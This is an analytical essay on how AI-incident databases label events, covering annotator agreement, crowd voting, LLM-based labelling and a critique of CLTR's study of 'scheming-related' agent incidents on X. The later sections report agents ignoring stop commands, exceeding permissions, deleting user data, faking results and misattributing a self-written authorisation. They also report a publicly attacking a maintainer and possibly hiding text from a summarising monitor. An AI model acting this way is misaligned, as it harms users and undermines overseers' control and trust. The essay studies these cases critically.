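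A high kappa from a small sample is weak evidence that labelling is consistent. In *Evaluation Blindness*, an engineer at Meta labelled 20 incidents without seeing the original labels and matched all 20, for a kappa of 1.00. But two people who disagree on 14% of incidents overall would still agree on 20 in a row about 5% of the time.

### Double annotation at CSET

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, developed a taxonomy of AI harms for the AI Incident Database. According to the database's page on the taxonomy, two CSET annotators independently classify each incident. Other people review the annotations, and CSET checks a random selection again before publication. CSET acknowledges that mistakes still happen and invites readers to report them.

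CSET's annotators answer several small questions before they assign a level of harm. They judge whether an AI system was involved, whether tangible harm occurred (observable injury, damage or loss), whether the technology can be linked directly to the harm, and whether someone could in principle identify a specific victim. They can answer "maybe" to many of these questions. If two annotators assign different harm levels, their earlier answers show why. For example, both may have thought that someone was hurt, but only one thought that the AI contributed.

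Written rules settle some awkward cases. A scraped elbow and a lost limb both count as injuries, while deaths have a separate field. If an incident has several dates, annotators enter the earliest. They are not allowed to record discrimination "based on expectation alone", for example because similar systems have produced biased outcomes.

Paeth and colleagues report that repeatedly revising the definitions, examples and process reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it. One reason is that annotators have different cultural and personal backgrounds. Intangible harms, such as violations of rights, are particularly hard to classify because it is often unclear whether the harm occurred or merely could have.

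AIID also hosts the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which covers technical causes. Its annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential" and save the passage they relied on and their reasons. This is more useful than forcing two annotators to agree on a cause that neither can know, because a later reviewer can upgrade a "potential" cause to "known" if a company publishes its logs.

When Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024, CSET's labels covered 214 of AIID's more than 750 incidents. AIID's incident numbers have since passed 1,800, and having two specialists label each incident would take a great deal of work. The alternatives are to use more people with less training or to use machines.

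### Many volunteers and one answer

Zooniverse is a website where volunteers help researchers sort large collections of data. One of its projects, Snapshot Serengeti, placed 225 automatic cameras in a national park in Tanzania and asked the public to identify the animals in the photos. *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2015) reports that volunteers made 10.8 million classifications of 1.2 million sets of images.

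Several people classify each set. The website stops circulating it when one of these conditions holds:

- the first five people all answer "nothing here";
- ten people in total answer "nothing here";
- ten people give the same species or combination of species;
- 25 people have identified some animal, whether or not they agree.

The species with the most votes then wins, even without a majority. If seven volunteers choose wildebeest, five choose buffalo and three choose topi, the database records a wildebeest.

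Experts checked 4,149 randomly chosen image sets that contained animals, and the volunteers' combined answer was right for 96.6% of them. *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) later reported 97.9% agreement with experts for images with one species. Five volunteers per image were enough to get 90% of images right, while the project used an average of 27.

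Accuracy varied greatly by species. The combined answer was always right when it was "giraffe" or "hippopotamus", but only 70% of the time when it was "jackal" and 50% when it was "aardwolf". Rare species had more errors, and volunteers mostly confused animals of similar size, shape and colour. The same pattern would be a serious problem for AI incidents, since a new kind of failure is rare by definition and may resemble a familiar one. Reviewers who have read hundreds of reports of ordinary software faults might easily classify an agent's first deliberate evasion of its monitors as another software fault.

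The spread of votes helps identify doubtful answers. Swanson and colleagues calculated an evenness score, −Σp<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub> / ln S, where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of votes for species i and S is the number of species that received votes. The score is 0 for a unanimous vote (by convention) and 1 for an evenly divided one. The wildebeest vote of seven, five and three scores 0.95. Wrong answers had higher scores on average than right ones, so researchers can send high-scoring images to an expert.

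Snapshot Serengeti has no "I don't know" button because volunteers overused one in an early test. With 27 answers per image, the project can still identify hard images from disagreement among volunteers. Two reviewers of an AI incident give too few answers for this, so they need a way to record doubt, such as CSET's "maybe".

Counting animals was harder than naming them. Experts agreed on the number in only 74% of the 135 images that more than one of them classified. In images with animals both near and far away, volunteers' counts tended to form two clusters, presumably because some people counted only the nearer animals. A clearer instruction would fix that with less effort than adding volunteers. Reviewers rating the severity of an AI incident can differ in the same way if one considers only confirmed victims and another considers everyone exposed.

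Repeated classification is practical for photographs, which take seconds to examine, but reading an incident's articles takes much longer. Reviewing each of 1,600 incidents 27 times would require 43,200 readings, and even five reviews each would require 8,000. Volunteers would probably be most useful for simple questions, such as whether an article reports any injuries.

iNaturalist, a website and app for recording wild organisms, needs far fewer votes. As *How Do Young Community and Citizen Science Volunteers Support Scientific Research* explains, an observation with a photograph or sound recording, a date and a location starts as "Needs ID". It becomes "Research Grade" when more than two thirds of the people who identify it agree on the species, with a minimum of two, according to *Quantifying error in occurrence data*. The observer and one other person can therefore be enough. If one person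 disagrees, at least three others must agree. Research Grade records then go to an international database that scientists use.

Researchers have tested these records against specialists' judgements and museum collections. *Quantifying error in occurrence data* compares iNaturalist records of flowering plants with digitised specimens from herbaria. *Determining Minnesota bee species' distributions and phenologies* calls the two-thirds rule "not foolproof", since nobody needs credentials to identify an organism. For that project, expert taxonomists verified a subset of Research Grade records from bee genera whose species are hard to tell apart. This uses scarce experts sensibly, because easy species would dominate an overall accuracy figure.

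*iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs* gives two reasons why agreement among users doesn't guarantee a correct identification. Some slugs can be identified only by dissection, so users can't name the species from a photograph, however many of them try. Users also confirm wrong suggestions from iNaturalist's AI, which tends to propose European or North American species even for animals in Brazil. Similar problems can arise in AI incident databases, where a news article may omit the cause of a failure and several reviewers may accept the same wrong suggestion from a language model.

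### Estimating each reviewer's accuracy

A plurality vote gives a careless reviewer as much influence as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to weight them differently by estimating the true labels and each person's error rates together. Their example was medical records, where several clinicians may record different answers about a patient and nobody knows the true one.

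Each reviewer has a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each answer for each possible true label. One reviewer might call 30% of moderate incidents severe but almost never call a severe incident moderate. The method also estimates how common each true label is. It then works in a loop:

- Start with a provisional label for every incident, such as the plurality vote.
- Treat those labels as correct and calculate each reviewer's confusion matrix.
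- Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each label for every incident.
- Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

The probability that an incident's true label is k is proportional to the overall frequency of k multiplied by each reviewer's probability of giving the answer they gave if k were true. Suppose that severe and minor are the only labels and are equally common. If a reviewer who is right 90% of the time calls an incident severe, and two who are right 60% of the time call it minor, the probability that it is severe is 80%.

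- If the incident is severe, the probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
- If it is minor, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

The better reviewer's answer multiplies the odds that the incident is severe by 9, and each of the other reviewers' answers divides them by 1.5. The resulting odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, although a majority vote would have called the incident minor. It would take six of the weaker reviewers to outvote the better one. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) explains that the model amounts to a weighted vote.

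How common each label is also matters. If only one incident in ten were severe, the same three answers would give odds of 4 to 9 that this one was severe, or a probability of 31%, so "minor" would be the better guess.

Estimating reviewers' error rates from their answers alone requires more data than most AI incident projects collect. With two reviewers and two labels, there are five unknowns: two error rates for each reviewer and the frequency of one label. The table of their answers supplies only three independent numbers, so many combinations of error rates fit equally well. Three reviewers supply seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough in principle. Because CSET uses two annotators per incident, its data can show how much they disagree but not which of them is more accurate.

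Some incidents are also harder to classify than others, which the basic model doesn't account for. *Whose Vote Should Count More* adds an estimate of each item's difficulty, and its model outperformed majority voting on real and simulated data.

### Errors that reviewers share

All these methods work best when reviewers make different mistakes. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the Dawid–Skene model's key assumption is that reviewers' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. If five reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right 94% of the time. But if all five copy their answers from one news article that is right 80% of the time, the majority will also be right only 80% of the time. Adding fifty more reviewers who copy the same article would not help, and kappa would be a perfect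 1. For example, careful reviewers who read only OECD AIM's mistaken summary of the Replit deletion would all label the data loss irreversible.

The Dawid–Skene model estimates reviewers' accuracy from their agreement with one another, so shared errors can make it perform worse than a majority vote. If two of three reviewers routinely accept the same software's suggestions, the model may treat them as more reliable and discount the third, who reads the articles. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) notes that majority voting is more robust than the Dawid–Skene estimator when the model's assumptions are wrong.

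*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a language model to classify each AIID incident three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. This reduces random variation between runs, but if the model misunderstands a category, the error will probably appear in all three. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) describes a better method, in which three different models vote on 6,639 incidents and a unanimous vote is treated as a sign of confidence. The models may still share errors, because different companies train them on much of the same text. Measuring how often unanimous answers are wrong requires comparing them with careful human labels.

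### The MIT tracker's pilot

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label all the AIID incidents it covers. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of how well such models perform. The researchers chose one incident from each of the seven risk domains in MIT's taxonomy and one more from each of the three most common domains, for a total of ten.

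Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports and labelled each incident independently. They followed the same instructions as the models and used no outside knowledge. There were five sets of labels:

- severity, for each of ten types of harm;
- risk level under the EU AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable;
- cause, including whether it was intentional and when in the system's life it arose;
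- risk domain, such as discrimination or malicious use;
- one of 24 narrower subdomains.

The reviewers' weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity, which is only "fair" agreement, and 0.56 for EU risk level. They discussed their differences and agreed on consensus labels. The researchers then compared eight models against those labels: four versions of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B, and Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time.

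With the original instructions, several models matched or exceeded the agreement between the two humans on severity, domain and cause. On subdomain, the models that fell short of human agreement did so by about one incident. On EU risk level, GPT 5.2, Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B all had negative kappas, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. Of the errors, 57% were too low and 43% were too high.

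The researchers then had Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations of their EU ratings and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. They tested each clarification separately and all five together. With the combined version, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five sets of labels. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same label in repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5.

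The final result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers revised the instructions and tested them on the same ten incidents. Instructions revised this way will usually do better on those incidents, whether or not they would do better on new ones. The researchers also used the ten incidents to choose the best of several models and sets of instructions, so the chosen combination may have done well partly by chance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that the sample was small and plans to set aside human-reviewed incidents for future checks.

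The baseline is also easier for a model to beat than it appears. The researchers compared the human reviewers with each other but the models with the reviewers' consensus. If two reviewers rate a harm 1 and 3 and settle on 2, their ratings are two steps apart, but a model that answers 1 or 3 is only one step from the consensus. Weighted kappa squares these distances, so the reviewers' disagreement counts four times as much as the model's. A fairer test would compare both the models and a third human with the consensus.

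Ten incidents are enough to reveal a large problem but too few to rank good models. If a model gets eight out of ten right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Each incident has ten severity ratings, but these still cover only ten events. The pilot gives good reason to rewrite the EU instructions and define severity more clearly, but little reason to believe that any model labels the whole database as well as an expert would.

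The promised larger study had not appeared by November 2026. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker's main page, still stated that a systematic validation study "has not yet been completed". MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* nevertheless states that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and lists an article as forthcoming. The severity scale now covers 13 types of harm, including three additions that the pilot did not test: psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge or beliefs), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

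Mengesha and colleagues, who include two of the MIT tracker's researchers, ran a separate test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku and a panel of human raters decided whether AIID incidents matched two questions, one about injuries from autonomous vehicles and one about chatbots and self-harm. For the vehicle question, average kappa was 0.56 between humans and 0.69 between the model and a human. For the chatbot question, it was 0.68 between humans and 0.81 between the model and a human.

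These averages hide some weaknesses. When the raters judged only whether the harmful event in the vehicle question had occurred, the model's agreement with humans was 0.51, compared with 0.80 among the humans. One rater agreed perfectly with the model on the chatbot question and may have seen its labels. The exercise had three raters for one question and four for the other. Mengesha and colleagues call it a sanity check and recommend at least five raters, a second model and repeated runs.

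People already use the tracker's labels as data. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that 3% of incidents would be "unacceptable" under the EU AI Act and 35% "high risk". *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 44,940 severity ratings, 30 for each of 1,498 incidents, to study how harms are distributed. Having this many ratings reduces the effect of random errors but not of systematic ones.

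Classification errors especially distort small shares. Suppose that 1% of 1,600 incidents are unacceptable and the model finds all 16. If it also wrongly labels 2% of the others unacceptable, it adds about 32 false cases. The reported share is then 3%, and two thirds of the incidents counted in it are mislabeled.

### Why engineers agreed more about production failures

Some reviewers agree far more than MIT's did. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025. The incidents involved the systems that run AI models for customers, and typical failures were timeouts, crashes and broken hardware. Reviewers agreed on root cause with a kappa of 0.89.

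That figure comes from a check of 31 of the 156 incidents. Two engineers first labelled about a fifth of the incidents with a draft rulebook, discussed their disagreements and revised the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. To check consistency, the team had about six of each engineer's incidents independently labelled again. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 1.00. If the sample had the same mix of causes as the full set, two disagreements would give a kappa of about 0.89 and three about 0.83.

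Even the bottom of that interval is well above MIT's 0.31 and 0.56, likely in part because Microsoft's engineers had better information. They had logs, performance data and postmortems, which are internal reports on what went wrong, while AIID's reviewers mostly have news articles. A postmortem often names the root cause, so an engineer may only need to match it to a category.

The engineers also had a narrower task. They assigned failures of a single service they knew well to one of four categories (infrastructure, model configuration, inference engine or operations), while MIT's reviewers rated ten kinds of harm across events as different as deepfakes and discrimination.

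Shared rules also helped, though some rules improve agreement more than accuracy. When an incident had several causes, Microsoft's engineers chose the one that appeared first in the summary. People can apply that rule consistently, but the first cause mentioned is not necessarily the most important, and a different summary of the same failure could lead to a different label.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) helps to separate these explanations. It covers 1,331 incidents involving children, mostly from OECD AIM, and measures agreement on a random sample of 150. Alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, was 0.73 for type of harm and 0.67 for failure mode. Reviewers with public sources can therefore do much better than 0.31 if they have a structured set of rules. But kappa was only 0.58 for whether an incident carried a credible worst-case risk. Reviewers had the same evidence for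 all three labels, so the difference must come largely from the questions, since people agree more easily on what happened than on how bad it could have been.

Missing information still limits how consistently reviewers can classify incidents. In 112 of the 1,331 incidents, the reports did not support any of the study's internal harm categories, so the researchers left the field blank. No set of rules could have filled those gaps reliably. I think clear, narrow questions probably explain much of the difference in agreement between the three studies, but their samples, labels and statistics differ too much to measure how much. To test the effect of missing information directly, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same incidents and rules, with internal logs for one group and only news articles for the other.

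Incident databases can improve their questions without waiting for better access to logs. They could replace "How severe was the harm?" with separate fields for deaths, injuries, money lost and whether the damage was reversible, each with "unknown" as an option. Two people could then independently label a random sample of 200 incidents. If each person spent 20 minutes per incident, this would take about 133 hours in total. If a model then matched their agreed labels 80% of the time, that figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The database could publish the level of agreement on each field beside the charts that use it, and revise the labeling instructions using incidents outside the sample.

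## Turning social-media posts into incident records

Many AI failures never become news stories. A programmer whose coding agent ignores an instruction is more likely to post a screenshot on X than to contact a journalist. Jason Lemkin's account of the Replit deletion began as posts on X. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) is probably the fullest attempt to turn such posts into safety data. The researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project. Starting from nearly 3.4 million posts, they used language models to find 698 incidents in five months.

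Existing incident databases that rely on the news have been criticised for favouring events with a human story or a measurable harm, and for sometimes taking weeks or months to add a record. An official who has to decide whether to shut down a dangerous system may need the information within hours.

### Scheming and "scheming-related" behaviour

Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the "covert pursuit of misaligned goals". A system is misaligned if its aims or actions differ from what its user or developer intends, and covert if it hides its activities, aims or abilities. An OpenClaw agent that deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring repeated commands to stop was misaligned but not covert. According to one post, Claude wrote itself a message authorising the release of a website, released it, and then told the user that the user had written the message. If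 the post is accurate, Claude's behaviour was both misaligned and covert.

Behaviour that is only misaligned or only covert, or that might be a precursor to scheming, counts as "scheming-related". All 698 incidents are scheming-related, but only some are scheming. The news site Common Dreams missed this distinction when it reported "nearly 700 incidents of scheming". CLTR's software records misalignment and covertness in separate fields, so it would be easy to count the incidents that show both, and that count would be more informative than the total.

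Until this study, most evidence of scheming came from laboratory tests. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and co-authors, which argues that many of these tests collect anecdotes instead of testing hypotheses, and that some encourage the bad behaviour they find. CLTR responds that posts from ordinary users describe systems at work, in situations nobody designed to provoke bad behaviour. That deals with the complaint about artificial tests, but social-media posts are at least as open to the complaint about anecdotes.

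The study relies on transcripts of what users and AI systems wrote to each other. Some are share links, which open a copy of a conversation on the AI company's website. Users cannot edit the text on that page, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider share links highly reliable. But the page may omit standing instructions that the user saved elsewhere in their account, which could have caused the behaviour. The other transcripts are screenshots, which can show agents working in a programmer's command line, where there is usually no link to share. However, anyone with an image editor can alter a screenshot.

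### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 | 0.49% |
| Unique incidents | 698 | 78% |

The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain an image or a share link, and include either a word associated with scheming or a sign of alarm. The researchers used more than 1,000 keywords, from technical terms such as "reward hacking" to "problem", "yikes" and a skull emoji. Such a broad search was bound to collect many jokes, advertisements and complaints about wrong answers.

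A cheap, fast language model then screened the posts. Its instructions favoured false alarms over missed cases ("When in doubt, rate it higher"), but it still removed 94.6% of the posts.

A more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read what remained, including the text in the images, and gave each post a score. This time the instructions were to choose the lower score when in doubt. The scale runs as follows:

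- 0 or 1: the post is irrelevant, or describes an ordinary error, a joke or deliberate misuse.
- 2: the post makes a relevant claim without evidence.
- 3 or 4: there is some evidence, but an ordinary explanation remains plausible.
- 5: the evidence is clear and an ordinary explanation is less plausible than a scheming-related one, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility.
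- 6: the evidence is strong, but the behaviour is limited in scope or severity.
- 7 to 9: the evidence is strong and verifiable, and the behaviour is increasingly serious, strategic or covert.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. Almost three quarters therefore have at least one of the weaknesses listed in the definition of a 5. A threshold of 5 is acceptable, but the total depends heavily on it. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a threshold of 7 only 30.

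The scale also mixes the quality of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour. A well-documented trivial lapse and a worrying event documented by a half-cropped screenshot could both score 5, although an investigator would treat them very differently. The prompt already includes a separate harm score, and adding one for evidence quality would fix most of the problem.

The prompt includes an instruction to give 0 to any post without a transcript, which contradicts the scale, where a claim without evidence gets 2. The model did not always follow either rule. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent reportedly published malicious packages to npm, a public library of software, and the evidence is an email exchange with a malware expert.

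### Four ways a post can mislead

Shaffer Shane and colleagues identify four threats to the authenticity of their incidents, and a remedy for each:

- Someone may fake a transcript. The model rejects scams, memes and promotional posts, which are more likely to contain fakes, and judges whether the evidence is plausible.
- The transcript may be real but the user's account of it false or exaggerated. The model lowers the score if the context is unclear or the user may have misunderstood or prompted the behaviour.
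- An ordinary error may look like scheming. When in doubt, the model must assume an error.
- The behaviour may come from an experiment. The model marks such posts and the researchers exclude them, though they acknowledge that the marking is imperfect.

All of these remedies depend on a model reading the post. The model has no information about where an image came from, so it can detect only careless fakes. CLTR's researchers looked into the background of some incidents, and they suggest contacting the people who posted them if a use of the data requires more certainty. They also print one screenshot that they say they cannot verify. It appears to show Claude trying to get hidden text past a second model that summarises its reasoning for users.

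They compare their data with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Regulators learn from these reports even though nobody can confirm every one. The comparison is a fair defence of using unverified posts to decide what to investigate, but a weaker defence of calling each post an incident, because a Yellow Card records only a suspicion.

Many of the incidents also rely on the agent's explanation of its own behaviour. One agent reportedly admitted that it had recommended a design out of "control bias", because the design would keep it at the centre of the system. Another had faked results and said it did so "so you'd stop being angry". These explanations are no more reliable than the Replit agent's confession. Shaffer Shane and colleagues advise extra caution with incidents that rest on reasoning traces, and the same should apply to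 apologies. An agent's actions are better evidence. When a Gemini agent reportedly changed a file on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to give itself permission to write as well as read, anyone with access to the project could check the change.

Ordinary errors are probably the hardest to exclude. A user told Google's Antigravity coding agent to clear a cache, and it deleted the user's entire D: drive, including years of photographs. Claude Code ran a command that removed a live system containing two and a half years of students' work. Posts about both events passed the threshold. Yet Shaffer Shane and colleagues write, in discussing the most harmful cases, that misinterpreted instructions or a failure to foresee consequences may explain such deletions better than scheming does. On their scale, a post with an equally plausible ordinary explanation should score at most 4, so either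 the model scored these posts too high or the researchers were too cautious afterwards.

They reply that there is no clear line between being bad at following instructions and pursuing different goals, and that incompetence will become a less convincing explanation as models improve. They may well be right. For now, "actions against instructions" would describe most of the collection more accurately than "scheming-related". The collection would be just as useful under that label, because someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a drive needs to know that agents delete drives, whatever the reason.

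### Five posts about Replit

The 895 posts that passed the threshold included many about the same events. The researchers removed duplicates in three stages.

First, a program converted the model's short summary of each post into a list of word weights, with rare words counting for more, and sorted posts with similar summaries into 809 groups. Next, the program merged groups that named the same product and the same type of action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", if all the posts fell within 60 days and the texts were at least slightly similar. This reduced the total to 690. Finally, the researchers reviewed and corrected the groups with three or more posts, which raised the total to 698. The appendix describes this last stage as manual, but its software list gives Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for manual review.

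The most famous story, about an OpenClaw agent that deleted the emails of a user named Summer Yue, accounted for 112 posts, an eighth of the total. The program correctly reduced them to one incident.

The review did worse with Replit. The program had put five posts from October 2025 to January 2026 into one group, and the review split them into five incidents. According to the appendix, two of the posts, one of them "a later report", described the same deletion of a live database with more than 1,200 executives' records during a code freeze. Two more, one of them a follow-up, concerned a separate case in which Replit's agent wiped a codebase. The fifth was a round-up of failures by several companies' agents. The five posts therefore describe two Replit incidents, plus whatever was in the round-up.

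The database deletion also matches the one Lemkin described in July 2025, three months before the study period began. CLTR dates incidents by when they were posted, whereas AIID's editors look for the date of the event. CLTR can therefore count an old failure as a new one if people keep retelling it.

Three or four extra incidents barely change a total of 698. The more important limitation is that the review covered only the larger groups of posts, while most incidents have no group. Removing duplicates eliminated 197 posts, 152 of them about nine widely shared stories. The other 45 duplicates can belong to at most 45 more incidents, so at most 54 incidents have more than one post and at least 644 depend on a single post. These could easily include an old story that one person retold in unfamiliar words.

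The program can also merge separate incidents by mistake. It grouped together six unrelated cases of Claude deleting users' data, including a mobile app's directory and a Downloads folder, until the review separated them. Such mistakes increase as similar events become more common, so any that remained in the smaller groups would make the published rise too small.

### How many of the 895 posts are mistakes?

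To choose a model for scoring, Shaffer Shane and colleagues selected 52 posts, including examples of the behaviours they had identified and posts that matched the search but contained none of them. Two experts scored each post. Their weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.70. The researchers averaged the two scores, or had the experts discuss them if they differed by more than two points. They then compared the resulting scores with those of nine models, each of which scored every post three times. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average kappa, 0.77, and was also the most consistent across runs.

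This is a better test than the MIT tracker's pilot on ten incidents, but it has two of the same weaknesses. The models only had to match the experts' average, and the researchers used the same posts to pick the best of nine models and to report its performance.

A larger problem is that the 52 posts were deliberately selected and included many genuine examples. In the actual stream, only about one post in 200 scored 5 or more. When genuine cases are this rare, even a very accurate model can produce a list with many mistakes.

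The relevant figure is the false-positive rate, which is how often the model gives a score of 5 or above to a post that describes no genuine scheming-related incident. Nearly all of the 183,420 screened posts describe no such incident, so even a small rate produces many false positives.

| False-positive rate | False incidents among 183,420 posts | Share of the 895 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 92 | 10% |
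| 0.1% | 183 | 20% |
| 0.25% | 459 | 51% |
| 0.4% | 734 | 82% |

The false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.49%, because at that rate all 895 accepted posts would be mistakes. The model therefore rejected at least 99.5% of the posts it should have rejected. That is impressive, but it doesn't show how many of the 895 are genuine, which could be almost all or almost none.

Fifty-two posts are too few to narrow down the false-positive rate. Even if none of them had described an incident and the model had made no mistakes, the results on their own would still make a rate as high as 5.6% plausible, which is more than ten times the highest possible value. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 posts without incidents, all classified correctly.

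Two people could find out with much less work by reading a random 200 of the 895 posts without seeing the model's scores. If they judged 80% to be genuine, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. At ten minutes a post, each reader would need a little over 30 hours. This would measure how often the model's scores match a careful reader's judgement, but it would not reveal skilful fakes, which might deceive the readers too.

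The model must also have missed some real incidents. It rejected about 182,500 posts, and if one in a thousand of those described a real incident, it missed about 183. The published evaluation doesn't show whether the true number of incidents on X was higher or lower than 698.

### Did agents misbehave more often?

The study's best-known finding is a 4.9-fold rise in the number of incidents CLTR counted, from 65 in the first 32 days (about two a day) to 319 in the last 32 days (about ten a day). Between the same two periods, the number of posts that passed screening grew 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and the number of posts combining AI with a negative reaction grew 1.3-fold.

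The three numbers grew at different rates, but they should have grown at about the same pace if people had simply talked more about AI on X or the search had started to collect more posts of every kind. The difference between the first and last months is also far too large for chance to be a credible explanation. A regression on the daily counts gives growth of about 47% a month. Adjusting for the daily volume of both kinds of post reduces this to about 27%, so the volume of discussion explains part of the rise but not all of it.

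None of this shows that an agent became more likely to misbehave on a given task. Suppose that 10,000 people on X gave agents access to their files in October and 50,000 did so by March, and that one in 1,000 of them posted a transcript of serious disobedience each month. Monthly incidents would rise from 10 to 50 even if the agents had not changed. General complaints about AI would grow much more slowly, because most come from people who use chatbots or have only read about AI. The number of posts measures how much people talk about AI, which probably grew at a different rate from the use of agents.

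New products could have a similar effect. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list nine releases during the study period, including OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex. An agent that ignores the word "stop" and has access to an inbox can delete hundreds of emails, and its owner is far more likely to post about that than about an unwanted paragraph from a chatbot with the same fault.

Users may also have changed what they post. Once a story such as Yue's has spread, a user with a similar experience knows that others will be interested, and knows what to photograph. Because posts with transcripts score higher, more posts would score 5 if users who used to illustrate their complaints with a meme began to attach a screenshot of the session, even if no more posts passed screening.

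Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the increase could reflect wider or more extensive use of agents, or changes in reporting. They also write that measuring a model's propensity to scheme would require the number of interactions in which it could have schemed but did not. Their abstract, however, sets the 4.9-fold rise beside the 1.7-fold rise without these qualifications, and readers may naturally take the 1.7-fold rise as a correction for everything except the agents' behaviour.

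False positives threaten the total more than the trend. At a constant rate of 0.1%, they would add about 31 posts in the first month and 53 in the last. Removing them would leave roughly 34 and 266 incidents, a rise of nearly eightfold, so steady errors would have hidden some of the growth. But the rate may not have been steady. If the model tends to mistake coding agents' ordinary errors for scheming, it would make more mistakes as posts about coding agents became more common. Reviewers could test this by judging all 65 incidents from the first month and a random 65 from the last, with the dates removed and the order mixed. A lower share of genuine incidents in the later group would mean some of the rise came from scoring errors.

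### How researchers corroborated the matplotlib case

In the only incident to score 8, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post accusing the volunteer programmer Scott Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice" after he closed its contribution to matplotlib, a library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Some posts on X also said that the agent had resubmitted its code under a different persona.

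The evidence for this case is much better than for most of the others because little of it depends on X. The code contribution and its rejection are public on GitHub, and the agent's attack was a public blog post. Shambaugh published his own account, and the agent's owner later shared its system prompt.

These sources support different parts of the story. GitHub and the blog show what the agent's accounts did, and Shambaugh can describe the effect on himself. Only the system prompt helps to show whether the owner wanted the attack. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the prompt was not explicitly designed to trigger such behaviour, and conclude that misalignment "appears" to be the explanation. That caution is warranted because an owner in this position has a reason to look blameless, and a system prompt does not show what else they may have told the agent that day. A complete session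 log would come much closer to settling the question.

Even this incident is not clearly scheming. The study lists it under "strategic misalignment" because the agent made its attack public. The most covert part of the story is the alleged second persona, which the study's main description of the incident doesn't mention.

The attack, which was the best-supported incident in the CLTR study, is also recorded in a conventional database, AIID, as Incident 1373. This overlap is unsurprising, because an event with several public sources is easier both to verify and to report in the news.

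### Later counts, and other sources of evidence

According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, AIID captured "only a small fraction" of their incidents because the news seldom covers technical failures without a dramatic injury. That is surely part of the reason, but so are AIID's rules. Many of the 698 incidents would fail its tests for harm or traceable evidence even if someone submitted them. For example, a coding agent's false claim to have fixed a bug may be important to a safety researcher but not belong in AIID.

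CLTR has continued the work through its Loss of Control Observatory, which started in February 2026. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives figures from the Observatory's report of 28 August: 306 incidents in July against 158 in June, and 1,664 in all by 9 August. AIID, by comparison, added 148 incidents of every kind between May and July, as Atherton reported in his roundup. (Sina's headline puts the July increase at 93.76%, but its text has 93.67%, which is correct.)

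The July increase looks less dramatic beside the earlier months. Sina reports that the Observatory recorded 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, and that the previous peak was 10.5 a day in March. June's total works out at 5.3 a day. Reports of such behaviour on X therefore fell by about half after March, then rose to slightly above the March level. If the 47% monthly growth in the original study had continued, there would have been nearly 70 incidents a day by late July, though CLTR did not predict this.

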